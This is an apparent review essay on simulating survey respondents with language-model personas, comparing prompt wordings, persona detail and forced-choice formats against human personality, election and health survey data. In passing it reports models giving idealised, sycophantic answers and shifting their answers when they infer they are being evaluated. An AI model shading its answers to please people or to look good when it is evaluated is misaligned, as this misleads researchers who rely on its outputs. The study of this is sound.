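Bai and colleagues mention excessive compliance with researchers' expectations as a known weakness of simulations. An instruction against idealised answers makes the researcher's expectation fairly plain, so a compliant model would give less agreeable answers whether or not it had learned how agreeable people are. Comparison with human data, especially the age curves, helps to separate compliance from such knowledge. If the instruction lowered everyone's agreeableness by the same amount, the simulated curve would move down but keep its shape. If the young and the old moved by different amounts, and the curve came to look more like the human one, compliance alone would be a poor explanation.

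Bai and colleagues put more weight on another remedy, which they name in their subtitle, "More Detailed and Realistic Persona Profile Is All You Need". They found that simulated populations came closer to human statistics as profiles became more detailed and realistic, though each further addition of detail helped less. Mercer and colleagues likewise found that people with longer biographies answered more consistently. Maggie, whose facts are written as full sentences, was among the most consistent, while Lee, whose virtues are listed in one word each, was among the least.

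However, detail can reduce flattery only if some of it is unflattering. A model that writes mild faults in a short biography may just write more mild faults in a long one. Bai and colleagues also used profiles of fictional characters from Wikidata, a public database, which partly avoids this problem because people invented the characters. But villains are more common in fiction than in real life, and a few of them could lower the average agreeableness to the human level while the ordinary characters remained too nice.

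### Why some traits move more than others

A ban on positive answers applies equally to all traits, but models produce some unflattering answers less readily than others. Lee and colleagues had difficulty eliciting high neuroticism and high psychopathy, and their prompts for low levels of the same traits scored 11 to 13 points higher on their 100-point scale. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) found that neuroticism was the exception among the five traits and fell short under every prompting method it compared. The paper suggests that safety training discourages models from expressing anxiety and anger.

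This can't be a general resistance to unflattering traits, because Lee and colleagues' prompts reached 87.3 for high Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and 85.4 for high narcissism. Lee and colleagues suspect that psychopathy is harder to obtain because it is closest to the harms that developers train models to avoid. An instruction might therefore make simulated people vain much more easily than it makes them worried.

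The wording of the items could have a similar effect. An instruction might make a model less willing to agree with favourable statements but no more willing to agree with unfavourable ones. In an invented example, an agreeableness scale and a neuroticism scale have ten items each. Seven of the agreeableness items are favourable, such as "Is kind to others". Only three of the neuroticism items are, such as "Is relaxed", and the other seven describe worry or low mood. If agreement with every favourable item drops by one point, agreeableness falls by 0.7 points, while neuroticism rises by only 0.3.

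A third possibility is that the model treats the instruction as a hint about what kind of person is answering. Personality traits are correlated in people, and a model that has learned this would change several at once. Okada and colleagues built their personas from published correlations between the Big Five, in which agreeableness correlates at 0.43 with conscientiousness, 0.26 with extraversion, 0.21 with openness and −0.36 with neuroticism. If the relationships are linear, people one standard deviation below the mean on agreeableness will average 0.43 standard deviations below it on conscientiousness and 0.36 above it on neuroticism. A model that took "no idealised answers" to mean "a less agreeable person" would therefore change agreeableness a lot and the other traits less. This closely resembles what Bai and colleagues found, and it could happen without any resistance from safety training.

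Scores on single items could help distinguish these explanations. If the model resists expressing distress, or merely avoids favourable statements, "Is relaxed" should change while "Worries a lot" hardly moves. If it has switched to simulating a different kind of person, both should change. The correlations between traits are worth checking too. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) checks them for personas with high or low levels of the HEXACO traits, using 500 people from Taiwan, Japan, Germany, Turkey and the Netherlands for comparison. It also compares the five human groups with each other, which is sensible, since a simulation can hardly be expected to resemble people more closely than they resemble each other.

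Whatever the cause, strengthening an instruction has limited use when it moves some traits more than others. As an invented example, suppose agreeableness starts 0.8 standard deviations too high and neuroticism 0.8 too low, and an instruction lowers the first by 0.6 and raises the second by 0.2. Agreeableness is then only 0.2 too high, but neuroticism is still 0.6 too low. If both effects grew in proportion, an instruction four times as strong would correct neuroticism but leave agreeableness 1.6 standard deviations too low, so no single strength would correct both traits.

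### Stating the traits instead

A researcher can avoid this problem by telling the model how high each persona should score. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) tested personas with specified trait levels on newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across seven runs, the specified levels explained 79 to 96 per cent of the variation in Big Five scores. The simulated distributions were fairly close to the human ones, with an average Jensen-Shannon divergence between 0.11 and 0.24, where 0 means identical. On need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking, Claude's average was 0.01 points from the human average when the prompt gave the levels as numbers. The main remaining errors were in the spread of the answers and the frequency of each score, and an instruction against positive answers isn't designed to correct those errors.

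This is a better result than a general ban has achieved, but it shows less. When the prompt already contains the trait levels, the questionnaire mostly tests whether the model can repeat them in another form, not whether it can estimate how neurotic a 40-year-old bus driver is likely to be.

Stated levels also failed when the personas had to perform a task rather than describe themselves. *Imperfectly Imperfect* gave them two versions of the cognitive reflection test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could describe an unreflective person, but every persona it played, including those described as unreflective, got all four puzzles right on both versions. People averaged about 2.5 correct answers on one version and 1.4 on the other.

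## Four prompt wordings tested on American election survey questions

Stating trait levels in the prompt has no good equivalent in an opinion poll, because describing a persona as a supporter of gay marriage gives away the answer to the question. Chapala and colleagues tried four wording changes that leave the answer open and compared the results with real survey responses. The change closest to an anti-alignment instruction was a preamble with a request for sincerity, which made one model's answers more idealised and had no reliable overall effect on the other two.

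### The questions and the changes

The ten questions come from the 2020 American National Election Studies. They cover racial diversity, family roles, gay marriage, refugees, health insurance, income inequality, gun rules, opioid addiction, climate change and the state of the economy. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1-mini each play the 5,441 simulated voters. All three models are old by late-2026 standards.

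Before anyone looked at the models' answers, five people tried to identify the most socially approved answer to each of the ten questions, judging by American norms. They agreed at once on seven and settled two more after discussion. They found no approved answer to the question about the economy, which leaves nine questions for measuring bias.

One of the nine labels is doubtful. The family question asks whether it is better, worse or no different for a family if the man works and the woman looks after the home. The annotators chose "worse" as the approved answer, but only 8 per cent of liberals and 3 per cent of conservatives in the survey gave it. "Makes no difference" seems at least as safe an answer to give an interviewer.

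The baseline prompt uses the survey's own question and a persona written in the first person. The rewording puts both into the third person, with "the respondent is" in place of "I am". Four questions received further edits. For example, the question about diversity's effect on the country replaces "a better place to live" with "improves it as a place to live".

The researchers judged reverse-coding feasible for six questions, and flipped the answers back before scoring them.

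The other two changes leave the question alone and add text to the start of the system prompt. The priming text tells the model that it values "logic, objectivity, and internal consistency" and puts reasoning before emotion. This arguably changes the persona, since many voters don't answer that way. The preamble promises no judgement, asks for "genuine thoughts and feelings", and states that no answer is correct or desirable.

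### Measuring the distance from human answers

Chapala and colleagues measure closeness to human data with Jensen-Shannon divergence. It compares the human distribution P and the simulated distribution Q with their average, M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

KL(P, M) is the sum, over all answers, of P × log₂(P / M). With base-2 logarithms, the result ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

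Suppose people split 50/30/20 over three answers and every simulated respondent picks the first (these figures are invented). The average distribution is then 75/15/10. The human half of the calculation is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.15) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.10), which comes to 0.208. The simulated half is log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415, because the two answers that no simulated respondent picked add nothing. The mean of the two halves is about 0.31.

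A simulation that splits 80/15/5 has a divergence of only about 0.08. That is a drop of three quarters, but the first answer's share is still 30 percentage points too high. A simulation can therefore have a low divergence and still lean fairly heavily toward one answer.

The divergence also doesn't show the direction of the error. If people split evenly between two answers, simulations at 70/30 and 30/70 get the same score, although one gives the approved answer too often and the other too rarely. Chapala and colleagues therefore added a signed desirability gap when they revised the study in October 2026. For most questions, the gap is the share of simulated respondents who give the approved answer minus the share of people who do, so the two three-answer simulations above have gaps of +0.50 and +0.30 if the first answer is the approved one. For climate change, which has a five-point scale,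 it is the difference between the average simulated and human answers, divided by the length of the scale. Neither version divides by the human standard deviation, so these figures aren't comparable with standardised gaps.

### Where the models started

The table averages the nine questions that have an approved answer. The last column ignores the direction of each gap.

| Model | Divergence | Signed gap | Size of gap |
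|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.172 | +0.224 | 0.314 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.141 | +0.117 | 0.178 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.078 | +0.187 | 0.198 |

All three models leaned towards approved answers. Llama-3.1-70B seems the least biased by the signed gap partly because its errors cancel. It gave the approved answer too often on racial diversity and opioid addiction and too rarely on gay marriage. On several questions, it favoured both extremes, while people more often chose the middle option.

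GPT-4.1-mini's largest gap, +0.43, was on racial diversity. That fits Weeber and colleagues' finding that social desirability effects were especially strong for race and gender, although the model leaned very slightly the other way on the family question.

Some of this lean may be political. On all nine questions, liberals in the survey gave the approved answer more often than conservatives did, and on seven the difference was between 0.44 and 0.60. A model that answered like a liberal would therefore have a large desirability gap even if it hadn't been trained to please people. Liberals and conservatives differed much less on the questions about opioids and family roles, so these are cleaner tests, although the label on the family roles question is doubtful.

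### What the four changes did

The next table shows how much each wording change altered the divergence and the size of the gap. Negative numbers mean the answers came closer to people's. The brackets show 95 per cent intervals across questions, which indicate whether an effect is likely to extend to similar questions. Reverse-coding has its own baseline because it covers only six questions.

| Change | Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
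|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Divergence | −0.026 (−0.058 to +0.005) | +0.005 (−0.054 to +0.064) | −0.019 (−0.051 to +0.013) |
| Rewording | Gap | −0.065 (−0.124 to −0.006) | +0.043 (−0.052 to +0.138) | −0.050 (−0.101 to +0.000) |
| Reverse-coding | Divergence | +0.026 (−0.182 to +0.234) | +0.121 (−0.189 to +0.430) | +0.146 (−0.210 to +0.502) |
| Reverse-coding | Gap | +0.012 (−0.256 to +0.279) | +0.157 (−0.207 to +0.520) | +0.114 (−0.312 to +0.541) |
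| Priming | Divergence | +0.009 (−0.039 to +0.056) | +0.015 (−0.020 to +0.049) | +0.042 (+0.002 to +0.082) |
| Priming | Gap | −0.051 (−0.147 to +0.046) | −0.018 (−0.056 to +0.020) | +0.042 (+0.006 to +0.078) |
| Preamble | Divergence | −0.003 (−0.048 to +0.041) | +0.007 (−0.005 to +0.020) | +0.043 (+0.003 to +0.082) |
| Preamble | Gap | −0.043 (−0.141 to +0.055) | +0.020 (−0.020 to +0.060) | +0.065 (+0.016 to +0.115) |

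Rewording did best, but only one of its six intervals excludes zero. The clearest results in the table are harmful, with priming and the preamble both moving GPT-4.1-mini's answers further from people's on both measures.

The averages conceal a lot of variation between questions. This is how the gap changed for GPT-4.1-mini:

| Question | Gap at baseline | Rewording | Reverse-coding | Priming | Preamble |
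|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial diversity | +0.43 | −0.16 | −0.14 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Opioid addiction | +0.30 | −0.06 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Refugees | +0.29 | −0.15 | −0.09 | +0.03 | +0.14 |
| Income inequality | +0.22 | −0.04 | −0.17 | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| Health insurance | +0.20 | +0.04 | – | +0.08 | +0.19 |
| Gay marriage | +0.15 | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| Climate change | +0.09 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
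| Gun rules | +0.05 | −0.02 | – | +0.03 | +0.07 |
| Family roles | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.90 | +0.01 | 0.00 |

Each question has thousands of answers, so the intervals for single questions are narrow. On refugees, rewording shrank the gap by 0.136 to 0.168, and the preamble enlarged it by 0.132 to 0.154. On health insurance, the preamble nearly doubled the gap, adding 0.172 to 0.198.

The preamble appears to do little harm on the opioid addiction question only because the baseline answers were already so one-sided. Almost all of GPT-4.1-mini's simulated respondents wanted the government to do more at baseline, and practically all did with either priming or the preamble, compared with about 70 per cent of people. Chapala and colleagues conclude that both additions tend to make answers more uniform, whereas a simulated population needs more varied answers.

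The strongest evidence that the preamble helps comes from Llama-3.1-8B. The preamble almost closed the model's gap of 0.352 on racial diversity, and it brought its answers on refugees, income inequality and opioid addiction somewhat closer to people's on both measures. But nearly all of the model's average improvement came from the diversity question. Without that question, the average change in the gap would be about −0.006 instead of −0.043.

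The income inequality question shows why one measure isn't enough. Rewording reduced GPT-4.1-mini's gap, meaning the approved answer was slightly less over-represented, but the divergence between the model's overall answer distribution and the human one more than doubled, from 0.037 to 0.085.

Llama-3.1-70B's answers on gay marriage got worse because they had no flattering lean for the reworded question to remove. They already expressed support less often than people's answers did, by 0.169, and the rewording moved them further towards opposition.

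### Questions that do not reverse

Reverse-coding failed mainly because of the family question. The reversed version asks whether it is better or worse for a family if both partners share paid work and housework. Nearly all of GPT-4.1-mini's simulated respondents called this better, and the flipped scoring recorded them as saying that the traditional arrangement is worse. But someone can approve of sharing the work and still think that the traditional arrangement does no harm. Without this question, reverse-coding would have narrowed GPT-4.1-mini's average gap by about 0.04, compared with about 0.08 for rewording on the same five questions.

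The gay marriage question has a less visible problem. It offers marriage, civil unions or no legal recognition, and the reversed version asks which option the respondent disagrees with most. Someone who favours civil unions has to pick one of the other two, and flipping that answer records them as supporting the opposite extreme. A reversed personality item such as "Don't talk a lot" is much closer to an exact opposite of the original.

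### Checks on randomness, subgroups and later data

In the main experiment, the models' answers were partly random, as they would be in ordinary use. Chapala and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1-mini always giving its most likely answer, and the effects of the prompts barely changed, so random sampling doesn't explain them. The preamble enlarged the average gap by 0.067 instead of 0.065, and rewording reduced it by 0.051 instead of 0.050. The baseline answers moved slightly further from people's, because taking the most likely answer removes some natural variation.

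The researchers also tried the rewording on eight questions repeated in the 2024 survey. As in 2020, GPT-4.1-mini's answers came closer to people's on both measures for climate change, racial diversity, opioid addiction and gay marriage, but the divergence rose for health insurance, income inequality and gun rules. This replication is useful, though it largely uses the same questions with the same model.

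A harder check used the World Values Survey, with different questions and respondents in the Netherlands, Germany and Great Britain. Among questions where GPT-4.1-mini initially leaned towards the approved answer, rewording the prompt reliably improved both measures in 10 of 24 combinations of country and question. Rewording worked in all three countries on whether a strong leader should be able to ignore parliament and elections, but it widened the gap in all three on whether children suffer when their mother works.

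The preamble's effects on GPT-4.1-mini differed sharply by subgroup. The average gap grew by 0.013 for simulated strong Democrats and by 0.141 for simulated strong Republicans. On refugees, it grew by 0.486 for the simulated strong Republicans, as the preamble's request for genuine feelings made them far more welcoming than real strong Republicans are.

There are two reasons to be cautious about that contrast. In the survey, 83 per cent of liberals favoured admitting refugees, against 36 per cent of conservatives, so simulated Democrats had much less room to overshoot. The researchers also drew each attribute independently, which means a persona can be both a strong Republican and extremely liberal. Few real people are both, so simulated and human Republicans are not quite the same group.

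Rewording had broadly similar effects in most subgroups, with exceptions at the political extremes. For strong Republicans, it reduced the average gap but increased the divergence. The similarity across racial groups is weak reassurance, because GPT-4.1-mini didn't reproduce the real differences between them. Its simulated white, Black and Hispanic respondents were no more like human respondents of their own group than like those of the other groups. Only the subgroups defined by ideology or party clearly followed the human pattern.

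### Can a promise of no judgement backfire?

Chapala and colleagues suggest that telling a model that it won't be judged may itself signal an evaluation. The idea builds on Salecha and colleagues' finding that models can infer when a questionnaire is evaluating them. A prompt that mentions "desirable answers" and judgement could make approval salient even while denying that it matters.

Something similar can happen with people. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) reviews remedies for socially desirable answers and finds that some make a topic seem more sensitive. But its examples are elaborate techniques, not preambles. In a list experiment, respondents report how many statements apply to them without saying which. In randomised response, chance decides whether a person answers the sensitive question. Both can confuse respondents as well as alarm them,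 while a friendly preamble about sincerity is unlikely to confuse them.

The data are compatible with this explanation but do not test it, as Chapala and colleagues acknowledge. The priming text doesn't mention judgement, yet it also moved GPT-4.1-mini further from people on both measures. Its effect on the gap was smaller, 0.042 against 0.065, but the intervals overlap heavily. Perhaps any long text placed before the persona weakens the persona's influence.

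The request for "genuine thoughts and feelings" may also have affected the answers. A model could take it as an invitation to drop the role and answer as an assistant, which would change the answers of Republican personas most. Simulated Republicans' answers did shift more, but a simpler possible explanation is that they had more room to change.

An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by testing each part of the preamble separately. One group of simulated respondents would receive only the promise, another only the request for sincerity, and a third an irrelevant text of the same length. If the promise alone widened the gap, that would be good evidence for the evaluation account. If the irrelevant text also widened it, having a preamble would matter more than what it contained.

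The preamble's failure makes it risky to assume that a sensible-sounding addition to a prompt will do no harm. It is not direct evidence against an anti-alignment instruction, which names the unwanted answers and tells the model to avoid them.

### Rewording also changes the question

Most of the benefit of rewording seems to come from using the third person. When Chapala and colleagues tested this change alone, it reliably reduced both the divergence and the gap for Llama-3.1-8B, and the gap for GPT-4.1-mini. The further edits helped on some questions and hurt on others.

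It is unclear why the third person helps. A question about someone else may be less like the tests in the model's training data. It may also reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever view the user seems to hold. The explanation that best fits earlier results is that the model predicts a person's answer instead of playing that person, since Li and colleagues also found less skew when they asked for a prediction. Chapala and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

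Third-person wording can also affect answers in some tasks. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compares how models describe emotional situations after "Imagine you are a person who..." and after "Consider a person who...". The overall pattern of emotions stayed much the same, and only a few models were sensitive to the change. Where answers did shift, models given the third-person wording described distressing situations as less unpleasant and less unfair. On a questionnaire about distress, that shift could make a simulated population look calmer, which is the error an anti-alignment instruction is supposed to correct.

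Some of the edits to the political questions also change the answer options. People in the survey could "neither favor nor oppose" admitting refugees, whereas the reworded question offers "no clear position". A voter who has thought hard about refugees and sees good arguments on both sides could choose the first and reject the second. Chapala and colleagues call the reworded questions a different instrument and have not asked people to answer them.

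This may not matter to a researcher who only wants to predict how people would answer the original question, provided that human answers confirm the prediction. It matters much more when the wording itself is under study. A polling firm that uses simulated respondents to choose between two drafts of a question can't first rewrite both in the third person, because rewriting may remove the difference the firm wants to measure.

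## Honest and flattering instructions given to personas with known traits

Chapala and colleagues could check their simulated voters only as a group, because a persona's age, party and church attendance don't determine its views on refugees. Okada and colleagues could check each persona separately, because they chose how agreeable or anxious it was before writing its description and so knew what results the questionnaire should give. They compared asking for honest answers with asking for flattering ones, and tested a questionnaire format meant to make flattery difficult.

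### Fifty people with assigned traits

The researchers drew trait scores for their 50 personas from a bell curve centred on zero and sorted the scores into nine bands, which set the strength of the adjectives. Each persona had five sentences, one per trait, followed by an instruction to answer every question as this person would.

When a persona has assigned traits, a researcher can tell whether its individual answers are wrong. Strong agreement with "Respect others" is an error if the persona is described as extremely unkind, but correct if it is described as very kind. If the description gives only an age and an occupation, the researcher cannot tell whether the answer is an error.

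Nine models played these personas: three sizes each from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families, all released about a year ago. Every model answered as every persona four times, once for each combination of instruction and questionnaire format, for a total of 1,800 completed questionnaires. Each persona's items stayed in the same order under both instructions, so item order can't explain any difference between the two instructions.

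### Two instructions and no neutral condition

The honest instruction is "to present yourself as you really are". The flattering one asks respondents to make "a really good impression" and present themselves in "the best possible light". Both come from a 1997 study in which the psychologist Adrian Furnham asked people to fake a personality test.

Okada and colleagues measure bias as the average shift from honest to flattering scores, relative to how much that shift varies across personas. The persona and the items don't change, so the shift comes from the instruction, apart from some random noise.

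The study didn't test any model without either instruction, so it can't show what a request for honesty adds. Suppose a model's average conscientiousness is 0.4 under the honest instruction and 1.2 under the flattering one (all figures here are invented). The shift is 0.8, whatever the average would have been with no instruction. If that average was 0.4, asking for honesty did nothing. If it was 1.1, asking for honesty removed most of the flattery.

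Okada and colleagues use the assigned profiles as their baseline instead of an unprompted condition because, without a known profile, a questionnaire could appear to remove bias just by pushing every answer towards the middle. That is a good reason to assign profiles but not to leave out the neutral condition, which would have required 900 more questionnaires.

If the honest scores averaged well above the assigned traits, that would show the honest answers were still idealised, but the scoring doesn't allow this comparison. For each questionnaire format, the researchers fitted one statistical model to the answers from all nine language models under both instructions, and fixed the centre of the scale at zero. Half of those answers were deliberately flattering, so zero on this scale doesn't match zero on the scale of the assigned traits. The researchers therefore used correlations to compare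 the scores with the assigned traits, and these would stay the same if a language model exaggerated every persona's kindness by the same amount.

The honest answers may already have been idealised. Both instructions open with "You will complete a personality questionnaire", and Salecha and colleagues found that telling GPT-4 it was taking a Big Five survey was enough to shift its answers to a single item. If the newer models react the same way, the honest condition contains a cue for flattery as well as a request to avoid it.

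*Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) also has no neutral condition. Seven models, given no persona, responded to scenarios that measure Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The baseline prompt says that answers are private and will not be judged, much like the preamble that backfired on the election questions. Another prompt said the answers would help decide who got a job at a psychological treatment centre. It didn't tell the models to look good, but most of them scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism than at baseline. When the job involved harming employees, scores on those two traits were mostly higher than at baseline.

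Popa and colleagues also explicitly told models to appear ruthless, which raised scores much more than the job description alone. This is mildly encouraging for anti-alignment prompting because it shows that models respond strongly to direct instructions to look worse, although an order to seem ruthless describes a particular kind of person.

### Choosing between equally flattering statements

Okada and colleagues tested a remedy that changes the questionnaire but not the prompt. On an ordinary rating scale, a respondent can claim every virtue. A forced-choice questionnaire makes the respondent choose which of two statements fits better, and if both sound equally good, neither answer is obviously more flattering.

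Psychologists have used forced choice with people since the 1940s, with mixed results. Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, describe one study in which faking had an effect of 0.26 standard deviations on a forced-choice test and 0.96 on a rating scale, and another in which it affected both formats about equally. Pooling many studies, they conclude that forced choice resists faking. They also found larger effects in experiments than among real job applicants, so an instruction to make the best possible impression is probably a harsher test than most questionnaires get in practice.

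Okada and colleagues built their version from 98 public-domain Big Five statements. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how desirable each one is in an adult, from 1 to 9, and the researchers averaged 60 ratings per statement. Because using models to judge desirability could be circular, the researchers compared the models' ratings of 100 personality adjectives with existing human ratings. Each model's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.95.

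An optimisation program then picked 30 pairs of statements. The two statements in each pair belong to different traits, and their desirability ratings differ by at most 0.18 points. For example, "Respect others" is paired with "Remain calm under pressure" (both rated 9.00), and "Cut others to pieces" (1.00) is paired with "Dislike myself" (1.02). Each trait appears 12 times, and every combination of two traits occurs three times.

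In the graded forced-choice format, the respondent compares two statements on a scale from 1 (the left one is much more accurate) to 7 (the right one is much more accurate), with 4 meaning "about the same". The rating-scale version presents the same 60 statements one at a time, also with seven answer options.

Here is an invented pair:

> LEFT: I make time for people who need help.
> RIGHT: I finish what I start.

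Suppose people find these two equally desirable. The left one measures agreeableness and the right one measures conscientiousness. The persona is one standard deviation below average on agreeableness and one above on conscientiousness, so the correct answer is on the right, perhaps a 6.

The statistical model, a form of item response theory, treats that answer as the outcome of a comparison. Each statement has a weight, which is negative for reverse-keyed statements, and its appeal to the persona is that weight times the persona's trait score. The preference for the right-hand statement is the difference in appeal, scaled by a constant:

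preference = (right weight × right trait − left weight × left trait) / √2

With both weights set to 1, the preference is (1 − (−1)) / √2, or about 1.41. Six thresholds divide the possible preferences into seven ranges, one for each answer, and a logistic curve converts the preference's distance from a threshold into a probability. If the threshold between 4 and 5 is 0.5, the chance of answering 5 or higher is 1 / (1 + e^−(1.41 − 0.5)), or about 71 per cent. A persona with equal scores on the two traits has a preference of zero, so its chance is about 38 per cent.

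In a real analysis, the trait scores are unknown. The researchers fit the model to all the answers to estimate the weights, the thresholds and the five trait scores that best account for them.

### Less bias, somewhat weaker recovery

Nine models and five traits gave 45 shifts to test in each format. Okada and colleagues treat a shift of up to 0.2 as negligible, up to 0.5 as tolerable with caution, and anything larger as a reason to avoid the format. They call a correlation of 0.70 strong and 0.50 acceptable for recovery of the assigned traits.

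| | Rating scale | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per questionnaire | 60 | 30 |
| Statistically significant shifts | 45 of 45 | 4 of 45 |
| Typical size of a model's average shift | above 0.5 | 0.5 or less |
| Correlation with assigned traits, honest instruction | often higher | mostly 0.50 or above |

On the rating scale, the flattering instruction shifted every model in the approved direction on every trait. Forced choice reduced the average shift in all nine models, and reduced it most in those that had shifted furthest. Some models still shifted noticeably, and larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones from the same company.

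The drop from 45 significant shifts with rating scales to 4 with forced choice slightly overstates the improvement. With 50 personas and a correction for the number of tests, a shift has to be roughly 0.5 or larger to count as significant. All 45 rating-scale shifts were therefore substantial, but some of the 41 forced-choice shifts that missed the cut-off may not have been close to zero.

The 30 forced-choice comparisons also give less information than the 60 ratings, and Okada and colleagues acknowledge that this may have put forced choice at a disadvantage in recovering the traits. It may also have made forced choice look less biased, because noisier scores make the shifts vary more from persona to persona, and the measure of bias divides by that variation. A fairer comparison would use the same number of answers for both formats.

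The loss of recovery seems acceptable if a researcher mainly wants to know which personas are more agreeable and has reason to expect flattering answers. When nothing in the setting encourages flattery, the rating scale is probably the better choice. Okada and colleagues give similar advice.

### A general shift that forced choice can miss

Forced choice has a more serious problem for someone who wants to know whether simulated people are too nice on average, because it can miss a shift that raises both traits equally. In the invented pair, if the flattering instruction makes the model answer as someone one standard deviation higher on both traits, agreeableness becomes 0 and conscientiousness becomes 2. The preference, (2 − 0) / √2, is still 1.41, so the model gives the same answer as before. On a rating scale, both ratings would have gone up.

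An unchanged answer has two possible explanations. The model may have kept to the persona because neither statement offered a way to look better, as the format is designed to ensure. Or it may have inflated all of the persona's traits equally, which would leave the comparison between the statements unchanged.

This is an old problem with forced choice. If a researcher gave one point to the trait behind each preferred statement, every respondent would total 30 points after 30 pairs, and someone high on every trait would look the same as someone low on every trait. Psychologists call such scores ipsative. The type of scoring also matters in practice. Martínez and Salgado report that faking raised conscientiousness scores by 1.27 standard deviations on fully ipsative tests but by only 0.49 on partly ipsative ones.

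Item response theory is supposed to solve this by recovering scores that can be compared between respondents. To do so, it has to estimate each respondent's general level from the answers, and the best evidence comes from pairs that set a flattering statement against an unflattering one. Matching the statements on desirability rules out such pairs. Twelve of the 30 pairs combine a positively keyed statement with a negatively keyed one, but all twelve involve neuroticism, for which the low end is the approved one. In every pair, both statements describe the more approved end of their traits or both describe the less approved end. A general shift can therefore affect the answers only through differences in weight between the two statements, and it would barely show if the weights were similar.

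We can't tell from the recovery figures how much this matters. Approved traits tend to go together in the population from which Okada and colleagues drew their personas. With the correlations they used, scores that perfectly captured how a persona's five traits compare with one another, but contained nothing about their general level, would still correlate at about 0.74 with the assigned traits, which would pass as strong recovery.

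The comparison of formats uses recovery under the honest instruction, but recovery under the flattering one would be more informative. If a model claimed every virtue to the full, its preferences would shift towards "about the same" and the profile would disappear. If the profile survived, forced choice would at least have preserved what distinguishes one persona from another. A researcher could also check the general level directly by writing one set of personas high on all the approved traits and another low on all of them, then testing whether the forced-choice scores distinguish the two sets.

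Forced choice also works poorly with an anti-alignment instruction. "Do not choose an answer because it sounds good" gives a model little to act on when both answers sound equally good. The instruction is meant to shift the average level of the answers, and forced-choice pairs are poorly suited to showing such a shift.

### Assigned traits are not real people

Psychologists can't know a real respondent's true trait scores, so they estimate them from questionnaires, observers' ratings and behaviour, all of which contain errors. A simulated persona's traits are assigned, and recovering them from its answers shows that the model can follow a description. Only tests against real respondents can show whether people who fit that description would give the same answers.

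These personas also leave the model unusually little to fill in. Most survey simulations supply an age, a job and perhaps a political party, and the model has to infer the temperament. Idealisation may well enter at this step, because nothing in "a 52-year-old electrician" keeps a model from producing a patient, cheerful one. Even a perfect result with fully described personas would not rule out idealisation in those simulations. Okada and colleagues expect richer descriptions, such as life stories or past conversations, to make the trait signal more diffuse and perhaps worsen the trade-off between bias and recovery.

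The sampled personas' traits may already reflect social desirability bias. The trait correlations come from a meta-analysis of human personality research, much of which relies on self-reports. Someone who shades every answer in a favourable direction will appear agreeable, conscientious and calm, so this bias could explain part of the correlation between socially approved traits. Personas drawn from those correlations would then reproduce the bias as if it were a fact about personality.

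## Health questionnaires where less flattering answers were less accurate

Okada and colleagues knew which traits their personas were supposed to have, but they had no human answers to compare with the simulated ones. For health questionnaires, researchers have published average scores from thousands of people, so we can roughly check whether less flattering answers are also more realistic. In data from O'Malley (2026), *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, the less flattering answers were further from the human average in 14 of 16 comparisons.

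### The same items alone and together

O'Malley tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1 on four questionnaires. The PHQ-9 covers nine symptoms of depression and the GAD-7 covers seven of anxiety. On both, respondents rate how often each symptom bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). The AUDIT covers drinking and its consequences and is scored from 0 to 40. The FANTASTIC lifestyle assessment is scored up to 100 and is the only one of the four on which a high score is good. In the prompt, O'Malley asked the model to imagine being "a random member of the public" and gave no other persona.

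In one condition, the model received each item in a separate call, so it had little chance of recognising the questionnaire. In the other, it received all the items together. Each combination of model, questionnaire and condition had 100 completed trials. Some models occasionally refused to answer items about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and O'Malley replaced those refusals with new attempts.

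The study appeared in November 2026, but the data are from April 2025 and OpenAI has since replaced all four models. None of the prompts contained an anti-alignment instruction. The study is still relevant because it includes a more flattering and a less flattering set of answers from the same model, as a test of such an instruction would.

When the items appeared together, scores moved significantly towards the approved end in 14 of the 16 comparisons, much as they did on the personality test that models recognised. The models reported fewer symptoms, less drinking and healthier habits. Both exceptions were on the alcohol test. GPT-4o's average fell from 3.03 to 2.67, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests. GPT-4o mini reported more drinking, and its average rose from 2.47 to 5.16.

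### Less flattering and further from people

GPT-4o's average depression score was 13.50 with the items alone and 7.34 with the items together. In the German survey that O'Malley uses for reference, men averaged 2.7 and women 3.1, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Taking 2.9 as the overall human mean, the standardised gaps are:

items alone: (13.50 − 2.9) / 3.5 = +3.0

items together: (7.34 − 2.9) / 3.5 = +1.3

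The answers to single items describe someone three standard deviations more depressed than the average person. A researcher checking only for flattery would still prefer them, because they report far more symptoms.

Depression scores don't follow a bell curve because most people score close to zero, so percentiles make these numbers easier to interpret. Kliem, Sachser and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,519 people in Germany for *Psychometric evaluation and community norms of the PHQ-9*. About 79 per cent scored 4 or less, 89 per cent scored 7 or less and 97 per cent scored 13 or less. The random member of the public that GPT-4o simulated was therefore unusually depressed in both conditions, and much more so when GPT-4o received one item at a time.

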